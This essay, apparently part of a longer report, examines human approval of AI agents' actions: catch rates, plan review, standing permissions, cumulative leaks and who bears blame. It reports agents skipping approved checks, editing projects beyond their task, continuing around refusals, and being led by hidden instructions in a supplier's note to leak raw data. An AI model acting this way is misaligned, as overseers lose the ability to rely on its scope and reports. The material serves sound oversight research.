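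The change in confidence may have done some harm. With the standard record, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases. A manager who asked them to double-check the answers they felt unsure about would have found fewer of the mistakes with the new interface.

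The study was too small to establish how large these effects are. The new interface's ticks also came from the agent's own record, a weakness many such displays would share. If the record wrongly marked a requirement as met, the list showed a green tick beside it. The user then saw the same mistake twice, and might have taken the tick for an independent check.

More time probably wouldn't have solved the problem. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and took less than four on average, but they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text. It was harder to see what the agent hadn't done, such as looking at a better source.

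### When showing more helps

Extra information can help an approver catch more harmful actions without refusing more harmless ones only if it differs between the two. An agent's explanation is often the same for both. An agent that wrongly believes a dangerous script is safe may describe it in the same words as a safe one, which gives the approver more to read and more reason to feel reassured. Observed effects are more useful because they don't depend on what the agent believes.

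An explanation can also help when it reveals something the approver can check from their own knowledge. A user can read "I assumed you are not a Washington resident" in a few seconds and know at once whether the assumption is true. Two participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study found errors by checking the listed assumptions against what they knew.

Another option is to give people the evidence itself in a form they can examine. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) analysed 96 tasks done by web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps were needed to check the answer. The rest were things like scrolling, failed attempts and dead ends. They then built an interface that picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters, so the user can correct a wrong filter and see what changes.

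Fourteen people each did four tasks with it and four others with a standard display. On tasks they got right, the average time fell from 168 seconds with the standard display to 130, and they reported less effort. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, which could be chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, people found the right one in 19 of 28 cases, compared with 17 of 28 with the standard display. As in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, a better display clearly saved time but had little or no effect on how many errors people caught.

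Saving time is valuable when requests are queueing. In the earlier example, 30 requests an hour meant an average delay of 6 minutes. If better evidence cuts each review from 90 seconds to 70, about the proportion Zhang and colleagues measured, the delay falls to less than 3 minutes. But if the designer adds an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read, without removing anything else, the delay rises to 22 minutes. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations slowed people down without making their decisions more accurate.

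Even a compact record is long for someone who answers 200 prompts a day. The effects reports in Wu, Chen and colleagues' system had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, or very roughly 150 words, while the raw logs behind them were about 70 times as long. At 240 words a minute, the engineer in the running example would need about two hours a day to read 200 of these reports. The engineer has 9 seconds for each proposal, which is enough to read about 36 words.

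Adding more context to good evidence can also make decisions worse. In Wu, Chen and colleagues' test, 1.0% of dangerous tasks ended in harm when the model was given only the command and its observed effects, compared with 7.8% when it was also given the full dialogue. A person might react differently, but designers shouldn't assume that everything else the agent can supply will help an approver who already has the decisive fact.

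## What a yes covers: one action, a plan or a standing permission

An approver who reads a request carefully can still misjudge how much they are allowing. Suppose the engineer in the running example is tired of approving `python restart.py`, which restarts a server, and writes a rule that lets any command beginning with `python` run without a prompt. The engineer is thinking of restarts, but the rule allows every Python program, including one the agent might write an hour later to clear a database.

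Every approval has a *scope*, meaning the actions it allows and how long it allows them. The scope the approver has in mind can differ from the one the software applies, and the software's scope determines what runs. Some designers try to make the scope explicit. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a permission system for agent skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads when it needs them. The user can choose "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Deny". Choosing "Allow this session" stops repeat prompts but doesn't give the agent access to more resources. The paper doesn't test whether users understand these options.

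### Actions, plans, rules and results

Suppose the operations agent's 200 daily actions make up ten tasks of 20 actions each. The engineer could approve every action, approve a plan for each task, write standing permissions, or check each finished result.

| What the engineer approves | Decisions per task | What they can judge | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 20 | This command and its target | What it adds up to with the other 19 |
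| A plan | 1 | The goal and the approach, before any damage | Whatever the agent discovers, adds or changes later |
| A standing permission | None, once the rule exists | A kind of action in general | Every particular case |
| A finished result | 1 | The outcome as a whole | Harm done along the way |

With 30 minutes a day, the engineer has 9 seconds for each action but three minutes for each plan or result, which is long enough to ask whether a task needs a deletion at all. The agent writes a plan before doing the work, so a result shows more, provided the engineer looks at the result itself and not only at the agent's report, which may be inaccurate. Checking a result still prevents harm if nothing takes effect until someone approves it, as with a pull request, but it comes too late for an email that the agent sent partway through the task.

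### Why users reject more plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for a single action, which Anthropic took as a sign that users scrutinise plans more.

But a plan also contains more to object to, which could produce a large gap by itself. If a plan has *n* steps and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, independently of the others, the chance that they reject the plan is

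$$1 - 0.97^n$$

With 16 steps, this comes to 39%. The formula shows that equally careful users could produce both rejection rates. It doesn't describe how users actually decide, because real objections aren't independent and many concern the whole approach.

People's reasons for rejecting a plan also matter. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) recorded what 16 developers asked for when they reviewed plans for new features in an open-source bookmark manager. Each developer planned one feature in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and another with Waypoint, a tool that marks a plan's assumptions and decisions and lets the developer comment on them directly.

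The developers sent back 21 of the 39 plans that agents submitted in ordinary mode and 21 of 37 with Waypoint. These rates are almost the same, at 54% and 57%, but the developers raised different things:

| Subject of the comment | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| What the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| How to build it | 7 | 6 |
| Questions and requests for detail | 14 | 25 |
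| How the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Steering the agent or the session | 8 | 2 |
| Agreement with part of the plan | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 54 | 83 |

In ordinary mode, 20 of the 54 comments were about presentation or the running of the session, and only 13 were about tests or what the software should do. A rejection rate doesn't separate these kinds of comment. Even a comment about the software's behaviour may express a preference, such as how many days a deleted bookmark should stay in the trash. The study also planted no harmful steps, so it doesn't measure how many the developers would have caught.

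Developers also approve plans without reading them carefully. Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check it later.

Closer review of plans is also slow. Reviewing and revising plans took an average of 8.2 minutes per session in ordinary mode and 18 minutes with Waypoint, including the agent's revision time. For the operations agent's ten daily tasks, that would be about 80 minutes a day in ordinary mode or three hours with Waypoint. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, but they didn't do significantly better on a short quiz about the code and the plan.

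Plans still seem a better use of an approver's time than single prompts, since people evidently engage with them. But neither the 39% nor the 3% measures how often approvers catch problems.

### What the agent does with an approved plan

Some developers treat an approved plan as a reliable guide to what the agent then does. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Several reviewed the plan instead of the agent's work, and few watched the agent while it worked. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave agents fairly small tasks, so the habit may be rarer or more common elsewhere.

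The software often doesn't hold the agent to the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix bugs. The standard plan in their instructions was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, change the code and test the change, but nothing enforced it. Some models often skipped reproducing the bug or did things out of order. When the researchers removed reproduction from the plan, two models often did it anyway. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced departures from it.

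The models were small or old by current standards, and the plan came from the researchers, not from a user who had discussed and approved it. Departing from a plan can also be sensible. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction step on easy bugs, where the bug report probably already contained what it needed.

Felder and colleagues studied a situation closer to the approver's. They had agents carry out all 32 plans that developers had accepted, then traced 51 commitments that the developers had added during review and that could be checked in the finished work. Agents kept 11 of 18 in ordinary mode and 31 of 33 with Waypoint. Waypoint also tells the agent to record evidence that it has met each criterion, so better review doesn't explain the whole difference.

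Six of the seven commitments that agents broke in ordinary mode concerned tests, final checks or delivery in small increments. Skipping a check can make an approved plan unsafe, because the plan may have been acceptable only with that check. Suppose the engineer approves a plan to back up a table, confirm that the backup works and then delete the table. If the agent skips the confirmation, it carries out a deletion that the engineer would not have approved on its own. The designer could prevent this by having the software block the deletion until the backup passes a test.

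### Permissions that outlast the question

Standing permissions are common, and many are very broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules such as the engineer's `python` rule, which are nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. The 5% and 43% appear to be shares of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who had written a rule had allowed almost anything.

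The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

Some of these choices may be reasonable. A user can run an agent in an isolated copy of a project, where a bad command destroys nothing of value, and Anthropic doesn't say how many users did this. But a rule written for a safe setting may still apply when the agent gets access to something valuable.

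A rule's scope can also depend on the software's mode. When a Claude Code user turns on auto mode, the software suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code and sends the commands they cover to the automated reviewer. The rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode. A user who remembers auto mode's checks could easily expect more protection than they then have.

Being able to withdraw a permission limits this problem. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents gave users continuing control over their earlier choices, but few of the systems in the literature let users edit or revoke a permission. To withdraw a permission, users also have to remember that it exists. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, the study of software practitioners, one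 interviewee wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active.

### Rules that postpone the decision

Writing rules calmly in advance should, in principle, help people who make poor decisions when prompts interrupt them. Yan tested this on 113 participants in the August 2026 experiment with the simulated assistant. One group was asked to approve every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. A third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

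The people who wrote rules blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 60% in the group that decided on each action individually and 54% in the group with the model. After adjustment, the rule-writers' rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32).

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still went to a prompt. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at the prompt, and only 15 had run under an "allow" rule. When prompted, participants who wrote rules approved 67% of overreaching actions, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action.

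Yan can't say why. Writing rules may have made people feel that the assistant was already under control, although they rated their control no higher than the other groups did. They also saw prompts only from categories they had marked "ask". That could affect the 67%, but it doesn't explain the weaker protection overall, because the 40% includes everything that "never" rules blocked. Yan assigned some of the rule-writers to that group without randomising, to fill it, but the 16 the software assigned at random show a similar gap of 25 points.

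In the private-information category, a "never" rule would have blocked every overreaching action and no useful one. Only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know what would come up that day, and "never" might have blocked something they wanted. Narrower categories might make firm choices easier. For instance, a rule could let the agent message one named person but require it to ask before messaging anyone else. Yan suggests this but didn't test it.

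The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But participants who wrote rules took 129 seconds on average, including the writing time, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved everything, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving would presumably grow over a longer period, since people write the rules only once.

### Within the permission, beyond the task

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something its user never asked for. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* asked an agent to change a single project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. Another practitioner gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and edited the project's README, the file that introduces the project to readers.

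In both cases the practitioner had a task in mind, but the permission described a place or a set of powers. The software's rules didn't include the task, so it had no basis for stopping the agent. Limiting the permission to one project's folder would have protected the other projects, and practitioners seem to want this kind of limit. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 81% were more willing to grant access with a clear boundary, and 56% wanted finer controls.

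A refusal also has a scope. Pressing "no" doesn't show whether the person is forbidding one action, such as reading the password file, or a whole approach, such as doing anything that needs the password. One interviewee turned down several of an agent's requests during a debugging session, after which the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee concluded that it had found a way around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether it had instead found an acceptable route.

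### Harm from acceptable steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a month of complaints for an outside consultant and tells it to share totals only. The agent makes three requests:

1. It asks to read the customer records, which it needs for the task.
2. It asks to write a summary to a file called `complaints.csv`, which stays inside the company.
3. It asks to email `complaints.csv` to the consultant, as the user wanted.

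When a person approves an agent's actions one at a time, each request can look reasonable even if the result is a leak. For example, an agent may copy customers' names and addresses into a file and then ask to email it. The email request looks the same whether the file contains names or only totals, so the approver has to open the file or know how the agent made it to tell the difference.

Approving a plan wouldn't solve this, because the plan would list the same three steps before the file existed. Standing permissions to read records, write files and email the consultant would make it worse, because the agent could then send the file before anyone had a chance to open it. The difficulty grows with the number of permissions. A user who allows ten kinds of action has made ten judgements, but the agent can form 720 sequences of three different kinds. Most of those sequences are harmless, but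 nobody will check them all.

Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating a request to earlier steps. A *local* violation, such as an email to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. In their main example, a user wants to send summary totals from some invoices to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the file for the auditor, so an attacker could cause such a leak on purpose.

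The study tested four approval screens, each on 20 volunteers. One was the conventional prompt described earlier, which had a 45% catch rate. The unsafe requests included both local and cumulative violations. The fullest screen quoted the user's original restriction and described the combined effect of the agent's actions. In the invoice example, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The volunteer then had to decide whether this broke the restriction.

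| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

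Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising the facts around the effect may have helped further, by about 8 percentage points over the plain log after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration. Organising them this way saved about five seconds per decision. When violations depended on several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen, so a single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

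Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to read closely than the engineer does. At 33 seconds each, the engineer's 200 prompts would take nearly two hours a day.

The statement of the combined effect is also only as good as the monitor that produces it, a program that tracks which files the agent used to make other files. In a separate test without people, the full monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. When Hossain and colleagues removed its record of earlier steps, it detected 16. A person who judges each request without its history lacks the same information.

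Designers can use that history to decide when the agent must ask. For example, a rule could let the agent read customer records and send email without asking, but require approval for any email outside the company once the agent has opened those records. The approver would then get a prompt at the step where the leak would happen, and could open the attachment before deciding.

### When half the actions skip the gate

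In the formula from the first section, standing permissions lower *g*, the share of harmful actions that reach the approver. Suppose the engineer's rules let half of the operations agent's actions run without a prompt. The engineer then sees 100 proposals a day, and 30 minutes allows 18 seconds for each. If the rules cover harmful and harmless actions equally, *g* falls to 0.5. At Anthropic's catch rate of 13.6%, the number of harmful actions that take effect in a year is

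$$50{,}000 \times 0.001 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.136) \approx 47$$

Without the rules, it would be 43. The difference is small because an engineer with that catch rate stops few harmful actions anyway. For an engineer who catches 90%, the same rules raise the number from 5 to between 27 and 28.

The engineer might pay closer attention with a shorter queue. The table shows what happens if the catch rate doubles to 27.2%. The doubling is an illustrative assumption, since none of the experiments measured how much rules like these improve attention.

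| Standing permissions | *g* | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13.6% | 7 |
| Half of all actions skip the gate | 0.5 | 13.6% | 3 |
| The same, with better attention | 0.5 | 27.2% | 7 |
| Half skip, but only a tenth of the harmful ones | 0.9 | 27.2% | 12 |

Doubling the catch rate only makes up for the harmful actions that the engineer no longer sees. To catch more harmful actions than before, the engineer also needs rules that mostly cover harmless actions. A rule that allows the agent to read the servers' status would probably do this, but a rule for every `python` command probably wouldn't, because it covers harmful programs as readily as harmless ones. In a session that begins with prompts switched off, *g* is zero, so the person's skill makes no difference.

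A standing permission does not reduce safety if the engineer would have approved every case anyway, as with the deployment script from the previous section. A rule that allows the script would remove a tenth of the engineer's prompts and leave more time for cases they can judge, but the script would still need some other check.

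## Who is responsible when an approved action does harm

Suppose the engineer's rule for `python` commands lets the operations agent run a program that deletes a customer database. The engineer wrote the rule, the company gave the agent access to the database, and the developer built software that accepts a rule that broad. All three actions were necessary for the loss, so identifying who caused it doesn't settle who was at fault or who should pay.

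### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean at least four things here. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968).

- *Causing the harm*: it would not have happened without what this person did.
- *Having the duty to prevent it*: a job, a contract or a law made prevention this person's task.
- *Deserving blame*: the person did something wrong and has no good excuse.
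- *Owing compensation*: the person or company has to pay for the damage.

A person or company can cause harm, deserve blame for it, owe compensation or neglect a duty, and any one of these can be true without the others. An engineer who approves a deletion command whose effect is unclear helps cause the deletion but may not deserve blame. A company may owe its customers money even if its managers did nothing wrong, because many legal systems make employers pay for harm that employees carelessly cause at work. A company that leaves nobody to answer approval prompts while the engineer is on holiday neglects a duty even if nothing goes wrong.

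Blame also differs from compensation in having no fixed total. If customers lose $100,000, every dollar the developer pays them is one the deployer doesn't have to pay. But if one person leaves a loaded gun on a table and another fires it as a joke, both can be wholly to blame. So proof that the designer built a bad approval gate, or that the approver was careless, doesn't by itself excuse the other person.

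### Who decides what at a gate

| | What they decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What a prompt shows, and what the agent may do by default | Whether the prompt for a script lists the files it would delete |
| Deployer | What the agent can reach, how many proposals each person gets, who the approvers are and what targets they have | Whether the agent can change the live database at all |
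| Approver | Yes or no, and whether to look further first | Whether to open the script before answering |

The developer and the deployer make choices in advance that affect thousands of approval prompts, while the approver decides last, about one action. The approver's decision is the easiest to find afterwards because a log can record who pressed "yes" and when, but probably not the meeting where a manager decided that one engineer was enough.

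Someone who runs an agent on their own computer has the roles in two of these rows, because they choose the permissions and the workload and also answer the prompts. No employer pushes them to switch the prompts off, but the developer still decides how easy that is and how clearly to explain it.

### Should blame follow knowledge and control?

The argument for blaming an agent's developer and deployer has two premises. The first is that people deserve blame for a harm only to the extent that they knew or should have known it might happen, and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. The second is that the developer and deployer determine much of what an approver can know and how long the approver has to find out. If both are true, much of the blame for a harm that the approver had no fair chance to stop belongs to whoever set up the approval process.

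The first premise goes back at least to Aristotle, who in the *Nicomachean Ethics* excused what people do under force or through ignorance. But he blamed people for not knowing what they could have found out with ordinary care, and noted that some laws doubled the penalty for offenders who were drunk. An engineer who never reads the prompt is ignorant in this blameworthy way.

A designer can answer that the approver accepted the job, knew what it was for, and could have refused or asked a question. People who sign a contract without reading it usually can't complain later about its terms. On this view, an approver who has doubts should refuse, and one who approves anyway is risking other people's property. Also, if approvers could always blame a poor approval prompt, nobody would be responsible for the final check.

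This argument is convincing when approvers can tell that they don't know enough, but much less so when the prompt looks complete, because they then have no cue to ask for more. Approvers must also be able to keep refusing. In the earlier deployment script example, the engineer had to refuse about 166 harmless runs for each harmful one. A company that tolerated this would have little reason to run the agent, so the engineer's choice is to approve or give up the role. Having accepted the role is also a weaker reason to hold the engineer responsible if the deployer later doubled the number of prompts.

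Approvers who can't spot a harmful action still have a duty to speak up when they aren't really reviewing. An engineer who approves prompts without reading them knows it and can tell a manager, who can then no longer claim not to have known. If the engineer stays silent while colleagues rely on those approvals, the engineer deserves blame for the false assurance, even if nobody could have caught the action that did the damage.

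### Three cases

Suppose the prompt clearly warns that the command will delete the live customer database and that no backup exists. The engineer asked only for a cleanup of test data. They have ten prompts that day and are in no hurry, but they approve this one without reading it. On both arguments, the engineer is to blame.

The deployer may also be to blame. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Working engineers may approve such commands less often, but a company that knows of such results and still lets one keypress destroy its only copy of the data is relying on a check it has reason to distrust. The company had a duty to keep a backup, however careful the engineer was.

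An engineer is asked to approve `make clean && make`, as happens every day, but someone has changed a file in the project so that the command now deletes the source code. The engineer's approval is a cause of the loss, but the engineer had no reason to refuse. They would have had one if they had known about the change, or if the company had told its approvers to open such files after every change.

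Otherwise, responsibility depends on what the developer could have done. Wu, Chen and colleagues showed that software can first run such a command in an isolated copy of the project and list what it deleted. A developer who knows that the prompts mislead people and could easily add this, but does nothing, has a weaker excuse than one who built the prompt before anyone knew how to do this. Sometimes nobody deserves much blame, and the only remaining question is who pays for the damage.

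An engineer with a quota of 500 approvals in an eight-hour day has just under 58 seconds for each proposal. If a careful review takes 90 seconds, the work would take twelve and a half hours. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the engineer will see about 125 harmful ones in a year of 250 working days. The manager who sets the quota can foresee, before the work starts, that there will be many harmful proposals and that nobody will have time to look for them properly, even though the engineer can't foresee which ones they will be.

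How much the engineer is to blame depends partly on whether they could have objected to the quota. Someone who would have lost their job for objecting has a stronger excuse than someone who only had to send an email. A professional also has less excuse than a temporary clerk. Former employees described Cigna doctors signing 50 denials in ten seconds. Those doctors had professional duties that no company target could cancel. If the description is right, they can be blamed for signing at that pace, and the company can be blamed for building a process around it.

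### The moral crumple zone

In practice, when an automated system fails, people often blame the person nearest to it, even if that person had only limited control over what it did. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and the people who built it.

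One of Elish's two main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled the valve to close, whether or not it closed. The operators believed the valve had closed and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Their mistake was serious, but the panel showed them the command instead of its effect, as many approval prompts do. The other case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots suddenly had to take over with unreliable speed readings.

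Elish describes where blame tends to fall, but doesn't prove that the operator deserved none. The term "moral crumple zone" applies when a person's blame is out of proportion to their control, so it doesn't cover an engineer who ignores a clear warning. We also can't tell from two famous accidents how often this disproportionate blame occurs.

Passi and Singh apply the idea to AI agents and warn that users could become "liability sponges". Their example is from 2025, when OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT and told users "you're always in control". They object that builders tend to supply buttons for intervention but neglect knowledge, observation and control, the other three conditions on their list. A person who lacks those three can't fairly be blamed for failing to intervene.

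The report recommends that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Deployers should decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun, and should give those people the time to do it. Their contracts should also guarantee them access to the logs, so that an investigation doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill. The report's laboratory fieldwork and interviews are good evidence of how hard oversight is, but they don't measure how often users get blamed for an agent's failures.

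### What the person is there to do

Blaming the approver for missing a harm assumes that the approver's job was to catch it. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price question this assumption in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which distinguishes nine roles a person may have in an automated process. These include correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision, treating the people affected with dignity, slowing the process down, being someone others can hold liable, and keeping a human in a job.

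An approver who is there to correct errors needs time, information and skill, while one who is there to be liable needs little more than to be named as responsible. The engineer with 500 approvals a day succeeds at slowing the agent, to about one action a minute, but fails at correcting its errors. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend and to equip people for it. Otherwise a company can claim that its approvers correct errors when they are only there to be liable.

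In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people can't do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for those algorithms.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and the public would then have a say. A company that applied this to the operations agent would test its approvers with planted proposals before relying on them, which would be hard for a small company. The requirement might also backfire, because a company that can't prove its approvers are effective could decide to run the agent without them. Green's proposal prevents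 this only if someone also has the power to refuse the use of the agent.

### Why blame affects repairs

If approvers absorb the blame, designers have less reason to repair the gate. Let *R* be the yearly cost of a repair, *D* the value of the harm it would prevent in a year, and *s* the share of that harm that the designer has to bear. A designer who looks only at costs will make the repair when

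$$sD > R$$

Suppose a better prompt costs $60,000 a year and would stop 20 more of the operations agent's 50 harmful actions a year, each of which does $10,000 of damage. It would prevent $200,000 of harm a year, so it is worth having. But if the designer pays for the prompt and bears only a fifth of the harm, it would save them $40,000 and leave them $20,000 worse off.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. When an approval prompt is misleading, that is usually the developer, who can fix it for every user at once. It is the deployer when the approver is given an impossible quota, and it may well be the approver when the prompt contains a plain warning, since the approver only has to read it.

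In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They conclude that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Passi and Singh likewise think the market now rewards agents that finish the job smoothly over agents whose work people can inspect.

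However, the argument is mostly theoretical, and designers have other motives. Anthropic published an experiment that reflected badly on its own permission prompts and then changed its default, even though users, not Anthropic, had been answering those prompts. Liability can also lead to worse designs. If a recorded approval is enough to defeat a claim, designers can most easily protect themselves by asking for more approvals, which leaves the approver with less attention for each.

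### Amazon's "user error"

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour outage in December 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, reported that the outage followed a decision to let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters repeated the newspaper's claim that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

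Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the interruption was brief and affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. It also called the newspaper's report of a second outage "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorization before any action, but the engineer had "a role with broader permissions than expected". According to Gizmodo, Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people.

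Both accounts could be true, since the agent could have chosen the deletion and the engineer's permissions could have allowed it. Neither side has said publicly whether Kiro asked before deleting anything, what the engineer saw, or who set up the role. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". If so, this may not be a case of careless approval, because nobody had to approve the deletion.

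Amazon is right that any tool with those permissions could have done the same damage, which is a fair argument against blaming AI in particular. But it also makes "user error" look like an incomplete explanation, because a role that lets any tool take down a service is a weakness in the company's controls. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Adding this safeguard doesn't necessarily mean Amazon admitted fault, but it addresses how AWS grants access as well as how one engineer behaved.

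Amazon built Kiro, deployed it and employed the engineer, so it held every role in the table above except the last. It also offers the tool to others, which gives it a reason to prefer an explanation in which Kiro isn't at fault. The employees who spoke to the newspaper were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their account either.

After separate outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon still cited user error, but this time added that its own systems had let the mistake do more damage than it should have (Fortune, 2026). Amazon said only one of these incidents involved AI tools, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

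### A human final decision at Minab

Outdated information also seems to have contributed to a far worse event on 28 February 2026, when a US missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, and other counts are higher. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps them select targets and plan strikes. A person approves what Maven suggests, as with an AI agent's proposed actions.

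DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He was describing the campaign as a whole. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes the retired general David Petraeus on the school strike specifically, but he was stating a belief, and no one has reported that he had any part in the decision.

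If he is right, somebody authorised the strike, but it is still unclear what that person could have known. The building had once been part of a military base. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that a preliminary military assessment found that US intelligence maps didn't show the building's conversion to a school, and that the building had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information "would have had little reason to doubt" the target.

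If this is accurate, the final decision resembles the prompt with the hidden effect, and the more important failures came earlier. Someone was responsible for keeping the maps current, and someone decided how much checking each target would get. "Human error" can be a correct description even when the errors were made by people other than the final approver.

The pace of the campaign raises the same question as the quota. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and former officials told him that people may be unable to keep up with such systems. The strikes averaged one target every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on a decision, because many teams worked at once and could have prepared targets long before. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International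 Business Times UK, 2026) says an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly blames old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. The deployer decides on staffing, and a final approver can't make up for those cuts.

Maven's role is still disputed. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target, while officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The Associated Press (2026) reported that, as of July, the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings, which were still unpublished in late October. Until the findings are published, the public can't judge what the person who made the final decision saw or how long they had to decide.

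### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires companies and public bodies to make oversight work. Its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess credit or act as safety components in critical infrastructure. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, usually the developer, and Article 26 applies to the deployer.

| The provider must | The deployer must |
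|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Enable them to understand its limits and interpret its output | Use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor it |
| Enable them to override it or stop it | Suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a serious risk |
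| Enable them to stay aware of automation bias | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Neither article gives an employed approver duties of their own. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

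An agent that edits code or maintains ordinary servers will usually fall outside the high-risk categories, and the Act excludes military systems. Someone who uses an agent privately isn't a deployer under the Act, so no one has a deployer's duty to provide training or time. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the evidence on warnings and training suggests that awareness alone does little to reduce it.

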